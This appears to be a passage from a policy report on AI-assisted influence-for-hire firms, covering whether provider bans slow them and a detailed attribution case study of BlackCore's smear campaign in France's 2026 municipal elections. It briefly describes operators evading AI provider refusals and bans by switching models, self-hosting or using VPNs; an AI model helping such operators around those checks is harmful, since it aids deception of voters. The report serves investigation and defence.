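The study's biggest weakness is that no person judged the replies. They were scored by a version of Qwen3, one of the four models tested. It did not favour itself, since it gave Qwen3 the lowest persona scores in both conditions, but a reply that a model scores as "sarcastic" may seem to a human reader like a bad imitation of sarcasm. All the replies were short and in English. Olejnik did not test whether they persuaded anyone or whether a platform would have caught the accounts.

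He concludes that restricting access to models may not be enough, and that defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns by how their accounts behave. His point about access is hard to dispute for short English replies, but the study is much less informative about firms that need long articles, less common languages or working software.

### Where the capability gap matters

The best open-weight models are far more capable than the ones Olejnik tested. He notes that in 2025 developers released open-weight models with up to about a trillion parameters, more than thirty times the size of the largest he tested. In late 2026 the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but only by months. The largest open-weight models need much more computing power than a desktop computer has, so a small firm would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company to run one.

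For short posts, the gap between frontier models and models a firm can run itself hardly matters. Models from 2025 could already write a convincing 300-character reply on a home computer, and Comm&Sense wanted comments of about ten words, to which a better model would add little.

There is less evidence about translation. CopyCop expanded into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025, probably with one of its small Llama models, but Recorded Future does not assess how natural the text sounded. The Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead without ChatGPT, and its first hashtag was an awkward Japanese phrase. OpenAI says the accounts switched to a more idiomatic version a few weeks later. The wider programme ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own machines, but OpenAI does not say what produced the hashtag. A firm working in a major language can probably find an open-weight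 model that is good enough, but a firm working in Bengali or Taglish would likely have to check the output more.

A banned firm that switches to a weaker model should struggle most with building software, since a mistake in one part of a program can break the rest. Even here, the gap between models delays a firm more than it stops it. Anthropic's report covers bans up to August 2026, so the user who built the Malaysian election platform used a Claude model available by then. Once an open-weight model can program as well as that one, someone could build a similar platform without Claude. Benchmark scores alone won't show when that happens, because long programming projects are messier than tests.

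### The case for making firms move

Some users seem to think that American models are worth the trouble of getting access. The team at a private Chinese technology company that OpenAI (2026) caught campaigning against American data centers used a VPN to reach ChatGPT, though it could have used Chinese models legally and openly. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports, even though colleagues had their own DeepSeek and Qwen models. The team and the user may have preferred ChatGPT out of habit, but their preference suggests that losing access would have been a setback and that they expected to regain it.

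Moving also takes time. A firm has to choose a new model, rewrite its prompts, test the results and perhaps retrain its staff. If it hosts the model itself, it needs someone to maintain the server, and an agency that mostly employs copywriters may have to hire that person. A busy firm would hardly notice the $200 cost of a ban in the earlier example, but a month spent rebuilding its system just before an election could lose it a client.

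The delay may also be very short. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, and by the end of the month the user had returned with a progress report. The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks or so at most, and perhaps not at all. A small agency would probably be delayed longer than an operation of that size.

A firm that moves to another model can leave new traces. CopyCop published error messages that helped Recorded Future work out what kind of model it was using. Switching models may also change the writing style or formatting of dozens of supposedly independent sites on the same day. Olejnik suggests looking for accounts whose tone and opinions stay unnaturally constant across conversations, which would work whichever model wrote the posts. But investigators can't rely on obvious mistakes for long, because better models and more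 careful editors will remove them.

The strongest objection to bans is that they can push a firm to tools where investigators see less of its work. While a firm uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider may see its quotas, its sales pitches and sometimes hints about its client. Once the firm runs its own model, investigators see only what the firm publishes. A provider that left a suspicious account open to learn more would be knowingly helping to deceive people, and for a firm like LKM every extra week could mean hundreds more articles. A short delay to identify the rest of the network is easier to defend than leaving the account open indefinitely.

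### Following a firm after its ban

No published study follows named influence firms after a provider bans them. The closest evidence is the case of the Kenyan marketer, whom Anthropic found through a tip from OpenAI, but that case involved one very small operation and ended with another ban.

A proper study could begin with LKM. Anthropic has a list of LKM's roughly 70 websites and the matching X accounts, so researchers could count the articles published each week before and after the ban. Anthropic has not made the date of the ban public and would have to supply it. If the sites stopped publishing, the researchers would also need to check whether LKM had opened new ones. If the sites kept publishing, other providers could search their own records for LKM's unusual template, using a description of it, without exchanging customers' conversations.

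A match would show which provider LKM had moved to. If no provider found a match, LKM might have changed its template, gone through a reseller, downloaded a model or hired writers. Errors in the published articles might help show which it did.

Studying LKM alone would not be enough. It is only one firm, and Anthropic named it publicly, so its hosting company, X or its clients might have dropped it for that reason. The study would need to include firms that providers banned without publicity, which the providers can already identify, and follow all the firms for at least six months. If the firms' output usually recovered within a week, investigators would do better to spend their time on the fake accounts and websites. If it stayed well below its old level for months, bans would be worth the effort even though the firms had somewhere else to go.

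## Whether the firm and its client can be identified

Sanctions lists, public registers and providers' checks on new customers all require knowing a firm's name. BlackCore, the firm that trained officials in Angola, is the best test of whether investigators can find one. Within seven months of its suspected campaign in France, journalists, platforms, a government agency and academic researchers had all investigated it. They found a name for the firm, but it may not belong to any registered company. Nobody has established who paid for the work in France, or whether anyone did.

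### From Le Monde to Reuters

On March 9, 2026, six days before the first round of France's municipal elections, Le Monde reported a smear campaign against candidates of La France Insoumise, a left-wing, pro-Palestinian party. A day later, according to AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026), a government agency and a security source told reporters that the campaign was foreign, but they did not name a firm.

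The campaign targeted Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. A fake blog by a supposed former colleague accused Delogu of a sexual crime, and posters around Marseille carried QR codes linking to it. A Facebook page posing as a real child-protection charity spread misleading accusations about Piquemal. Most of the central fake accounts vanished soon after Le Monde's article exposed the campaign, which left later investigators with less evidence.

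The firm's name came out on May 13. In *Exclusive-France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*, Stargardter and Satter (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter, who claimed only that French authorities were examining whether BlackCore had run the campaign, at least in part.

Their best evidence linking BlackCore to the French campaign is indirect. Someone had given them BlackCore documents in which the firm took credit for a 14-week social media operation on behalf of an African government. When they asked Meta about that operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign. Meta had removed accounts and pages that originated in Israel and "primarily targeted France".

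Both connections have weaknesses. The person who supplied the documents is anonymous, and a firm can take credit for someone else's work. Meta did not say who was responsible or publish its evidence. But a forger is unlikely to have picked, by luck, an African operation that Meta could tie to France.

Stargardter and Satter could not find BlackCore in Israeli corporate records, verify where it was based, or establish who was behind it. The firm never replied, and its website and LinkedIn page went offline.

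### What Viginum found

Viginum's technical report, published on June 11, calls the operation "Rokh Solis". The name refers to a collection of websites, accounts and methods, which the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* calls an "information manipulation set" in English. Investigators can use such a label to connect one campaign to another before they know who is responsible.

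Investigators first had to show that the websites belonged together. Someone had registered four of them between February 9 and 19 and put them behind Cloudflare, a service that conceals a site's real server. Viginum got around this with a "pingback", a WordPress feature that lets one site notify another of a link. The reply comes directly from the real server and reveals its address. At least two of the sites shared an address, and images on three of them listed the same author. Viginum has high confidence that the four sites form a single network.

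The signs of foreign involvement were mostly careless mistakes:

- Some image files on a site that posed as a guide for Muslim voters had Hebrew characters in their names.
- A related site contained traces of a design account with a Hebrew name, apparently located in Israel.
- A TikTok account for an invented French Catholic movement also appeared to be in Israel. The audio on one of its videos still carried an old account name, "IrelandRealNews".
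- Fake X accounts that followed the blog about Delogu had been sharing French posts by ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation.

Viginum concludes that a foreign actor was involved "at least indirectly". Any one of these clues could mislead. Anyone can type a file name in Hebrew, and two other TikTok accounts in the operation appeared to be in Britain. Faking all of them would be harder, because they come from several services and the TikTok account dates from 2024.

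The connection to BlackCore rests on timing, methods and servers. Someone registered the firm's web domain on August 22, 2025, the month in which most of those X accounts changed their usernames. On a demonstration page, BlackCore claimed to have 1,600 avatars and described placing them in Facebook groups, as the French operation had done. Many influence firms could make the same claims, so the servers are better evidence. One BlackCore page shared a server address with two other domains, which led Viginum to login pages for what looked like tools for managing avatars and finding Facebook groups.

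Viginum writes in a heading of its report that an Israeli company was "probably" behind the campaigns. But in the text below, it writes that it can't yet determine with enough confidence which private company ran the operation or exactly what that company did, because BlackCore operates among so many Israeli cyber companies. Viginum's deputy head was even more cautious, telling Pédech that Rokh Solis "could" share characteristics with BlackCore's activity.

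Some of the agreement between sources is also circular. Viginum cites Reuters, Libération and Haaretz as confirming that BlackCore exists and works in the influence business, but the Reuters story was partly about what French officials already suspected. Only the leaked documents and Meta's reply in that story add independent evidence.

Both investigations raise doubts about BlackCore's legal existence. Viginum calls it a "pseudo-company" that is apparently not listed in Israel's company register. BlackCore could be the trading name of a registered company, or a brand that a few freelancers used for a year.

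### New York, Scotland and Togo

At a press conference on the day the report came out, Viginum's chief, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the same methods had apparently been used in operations in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York. The evidence is much stronger for some of these places than for others.

The evidence for New York is thin. Viginum listed 39 fake Facebook accounts used in the French operation. Several of them joined New York neighbourhood groups in October 2025, a month before the city elected Zohran Mamdani as mayor, and two shared posts by a rival candidate, Andrew Cuomo. But accounts from the same list also joined groups for used cars in Kentucky and for people learning the keyboard, so joining a group is weak evidence of an account's purpose. Nothing in Viginum's report suggests that Cuomo's campaign knew about the posts.

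In Scotland the activity itself is clear. At least 256 fake accounts left about 1,400 comments in four bursts between January 6 and May 8, 2026, mostly under posts by First Minister John Swinney, his party and his office. The Scottish National Party's head of digital described an "unprecedented level of negative reactions" from what looked like AI-generated bots, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*.

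Those comments are linked to BlackCore only indirectly, through a fake Palestinian charity that the same accounts had promoted. The charity's website shared a mail server with one of the domains that Viginum had found at BlackCore's server address. Only three domains used that mail server, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence. However, the accounts mostly commented on lifestyle topics and cryptocurrency, so they may belong to a supplier that rents them to many customers, including BlackCore.

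A phone number on the same charity's website led Viginum to a TikTok account that promoted an Israeli hospital in Togo. The customer who ordered the charity's logo on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, also ordered AI videos there, apparently meant for viewers in Togo or Gabon.

The same customer had commissioned a website for an Israeli company, and Viginum points out that the site used the same server addresses as BlackCore's. Those appear to be addresses that the website builder Wix gives its customers generally. If so, a vast number of unrelated sites share them, and the match is close to worthless as evidence. The shared mail server is much stronger evidence because almost nobody else was using it.

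### Angola

Angola is the only place where the evidence points to a client. Viginum found 48 active Facebook accounts, with Portuguese names and AI-generated photographs, promoting posts by the Angolan government and the ruling party, the MPLA. Some of these accounts overlapped with the French operation. One had changed its name from Alex Dupuis to Carlos Fernandes, and several left comments in French under Portuguese government posts. A page on BlackCore's website referred to training that the firm had given Angola's government in February 2026.

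On September 17, three months after Viginum's report, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto gave a fuller account of that training. *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes a programme for Angolan government employees that included launching an influence operation under supervision. The researchers also examined how the firm builds fake profiles and reports its results to clients. They call BlackCore "an Israeli influence-for-hire company" and don't express Viginum's doubts about its legal status.

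The African government in the documents Reuters saw may also be Angola's. The operation described there began in January, which would fit, but Stargardter and Satter do not name the country. Angola's government did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Viginum's findings in June.

### BlackCore and generative AI

Viginum found generative AI throughout the material it studied. The fake guide for Muslim voters used a logo and illustrations made with Google's Gemini, and at least one file name still contained "Gemini_Generated_Image". The blog about Delogu also used Gemini images, and many accounts had AI-generated profile photos. Viginum says a language model produced the comments that promoted the fake charity, but does not say which model or how it could tell. One tool on the shared server also seemed to use a language model to turn a user's request into keywords and search for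 matching Facebook groups.

This is good evidence that the operation used AI. Whether BlackCore used it depends on the same uncertain link between the firm and the operation. No AI provider is known to have reported a BlackCore account. Google could probably reveal the most, because it runs Gemini and might be able to trace the images to an account. Two of Stargardter and Satter's sources said Google had independently spotted aspects of the French operation on its services, but they gave no details. Google did not reply to the reporters.

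### What each investigator can see

| Investigator | Can see | Usually can't see | Contribution to the BlackCore case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, billing details, sometimes a client's brief | Who pays the firm | None published |
| Social media platform | Logins, links between accounts, payments for adverts | The firm's contracts | Meta tied the African network to the French one |
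| Open-source investigator | Websites, servers, file data, old account names | Bank records, private messages | Viginum and the Citizen Lab traced the firm's websites |
| Journalist | Leaked documents, and sales pitches if the reporter poses as a client | Records that nobody will hand over | Reuters obtained the firm's documents and named it |
| Prosecutor | Bank, phone and hosting records that a court can order | Records abroad, unless another country helps | No published result |

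Viginum belongs to the French state but works like an outside researcher, and its deputy head told Pédech that open-source methods could not identify a client. Prosecutors can demand records, but they started slowly. Mediacités (2026) reported that on May 20 Piquemal accused the government in parliament of shelving a report on the affair, after Le Canard Enchaîné claimed that nobody had opened an inquiry into the firm. The interior minister answered that prosecutors were already investigating. A week later, Paris prosecutors opened a wider inquiry that would include elements of the separate inquiries in Marseille and Toulouse, according to Reuters (2026).

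### Following the money to the client

Whoever ran the French campaign had to pay for several things, each of which left an invoice, a card payment or a person whom French police could try to trace. Piquemal reported disparaging adverts in a regional newspaper, La Dépêche du Midi. Viginum found that the operators had paid a press-release service to place an article about the fake voter guide on legitimate sites, including the Associated Press's. Someone also put up the posters in Marseille.

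Those payments would probably lead investigators only to the firm, because the firm pays its suppliers. To find the client, they need records of the money coming in, which are probably held by a bank outside France. France needs Israeli records to finish its case, and Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said in June that it had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and help find out who was behind the smears. Israel's foreign ministry had said in May that it was not aware of the firm. After Lecornu's request, the Israeli embassy denied any intention to interfere in French politics and said it was waiting for details from the French investigation before conducting its own, L'Orient Today reported.

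Investigators have the best chance of identifying a client when a provider or a leaker can suggest who it is and a prosecutor can prove it. If Google could match the Gemini images to an account, for example, a court could order Google to hand over the payment details. The card might belong to a registered company, and an Israeli court could then order that company's bank to show who had paid it before February 2026. Meta's login data could confirm that the people using the Gemini account also ran the fake accounts. If the payer turned out to be a consultancy, investigators would also need the consultancy's bank records to see who had paid it.

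Reporters who pose as clients can help identify a firm, but they are less likely to find its other clients. The journalists who fooled Team Jorge often could not find out who had paid for its past campaigns.

In the few cases where the client is known, documents usually revealed who it was. Hacked correspondence showed Social Design Agency reporting to the Kremlin, Clock Tower X had to disclose its contract with Israel, and BlackCore described its Angolan training on a web page. LKM's clients remain unknown even though Anthropic had the firm's prompts, perhaps because those prompts were only templates for articles. An AI provider is more likely to identify a client when the firm also uses the model for proposals, invoices and progress reports.

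Some campaigns may have no client. Brillant said Viginum could not identify the sponsors of the French operation, "if indeed they exist". A new firm might smear a few candidates to have something to show customers, or because its owners dislike the candidates' party. Knowing who benefits doesn't show whether there was a client, or who it was, since LFI has many opponents and most have never hired such a firm.

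### Naming the wrong firm

The French operation produced at least one apparent false lead. In October 2025, members and staff of the far-right Rassemblement National received threatening WhatsApp messages signed by Forsane Alizza, a defunct Islamist group. The news site Atlantico apparently suggested that Russia might be responsible. Viginum later linked the text of the messages to a website it attributes to Rokh Solis. Russia was a sensible guess, because Russian operations had often posed as other groups in France, but a government that acted on it would probably have blamed the wrong country.

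Commentators have also been quick to name a client. Blast, a French news site, ran a headline accusing ELNET of trying to stifle LFI candidates. Viginum found that fake accounts had shared ELNET's posts, but this does not show that ELNET ordered or paid for the smears. An operator might share an organisation's posts to give its accounts a believable history, or because another customer asked it to.

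Viginum's report creates a similar risk by naming several companies and people whose domains, addresses or social contacts appeared in connection with BlackCore's servers. One login page names a registered Israeli company as the maker of an avatar tool, but a company can write software without knowing how a buyer uses it. A bank that finds a customer's name in the report may drop that customer without reading that the exact roles of those named are unknown. The Turkish company that says Anthropic confused it with BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri has much the same problem.

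Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Voters in Marseille and Toulouse knew before the election that the smears were part of a foreign campaign. That was the most useful thing for them to know, and officials could tell them without naming a firm. The firm's name mattered more to prosecutors and to anyone thinking of hiring it. Publishing the name also warned BlackCore, which took down its website within weeks, so investigators should save copies of everything before they publish. They should also state separately how confident they are about the accounts, the firm and the client.

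### How much proof each remedy needs

| Remedy | What someone has to show | Is the public evidence on BlackCore enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by a platform | The accounts work together and hide who runs them | Yes; Meta acted without naming a culprit |
| Ban by an AI provider | The account broke the usage policy | Yes, if the provider can find the account |
| Sanctions | An identifiable person or company did something that the sanctions law covers | No; the legal identity is missing, and few sanctions laws would apply |
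| Penalty for not registering | The firm worked for a client that the law covers | Not in France, where no client is known |
| Criminal conviction | Particular people committed an offence | No; nobody is known to have been charged |
| Annulment of an election | The interference affected the vote | No, according to a court in Toulouse |

The first two remedies need the least proof because they do the least harm if applied by mistake. A platform can restore an account it closed wrongly. Sanctions and criminal convictions are much harder to undo, so governments and courts rightly ask for more proof. A sanctions list could name the people behind BlackCore instead of the firm, but someone would first have to identify them.

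After losing in Toulouse, Piquemal filed a criminal complaint and called for the vote to be voided (Schumann, 2026, *French municipal elections hit with foreign interference allegations*). The administrative court rejected his case on October 14. It accepted that the interference was real but found no proof that the false information had specifically reached voters in Toulouse (Cérez, 2026, *Municipales 2026, François Piquemal saisit le Conseil d’État*). By November 18 he had appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. His lawyers object that the ruling puts the whole burden of proof on the victim.

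They have a point, since Meta and TikTok hold the best data on who saw the posts and a defeated candidate can't easily get it. But the available evidence suggests that few people saw them. Viginum found that the fake charity's posts about Piquemal got no reactions, and its deputy head told Pédech that none of the four foreign operations was likely to have distorted what voters knew. The size of Piquemal's defeat matters too, because a small effect can change only a close result. Stargardter and Satter call the run-off narrow, while Cérez calls it a heavy defeat.

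A much lower standard would also be easy to abuse. If a foreign smear were enough to annul a vote even if no one saw it, a hostile firm could overturn an election by building a cheap website smearing the candidate it expected to lose.

A court annulled the municipal election in Montargis, a town south of Paris. Lemarc (2026) reports in *Les élections municipales en passe d'être annulées dans plusieurs grandes communes* that the winning candidate had circulated a defamatory video between the two rounds. The court knew who had spread the video. In Toulouse, even a signed contract between BlackCore and a client would not show how many voters had seen the smears.
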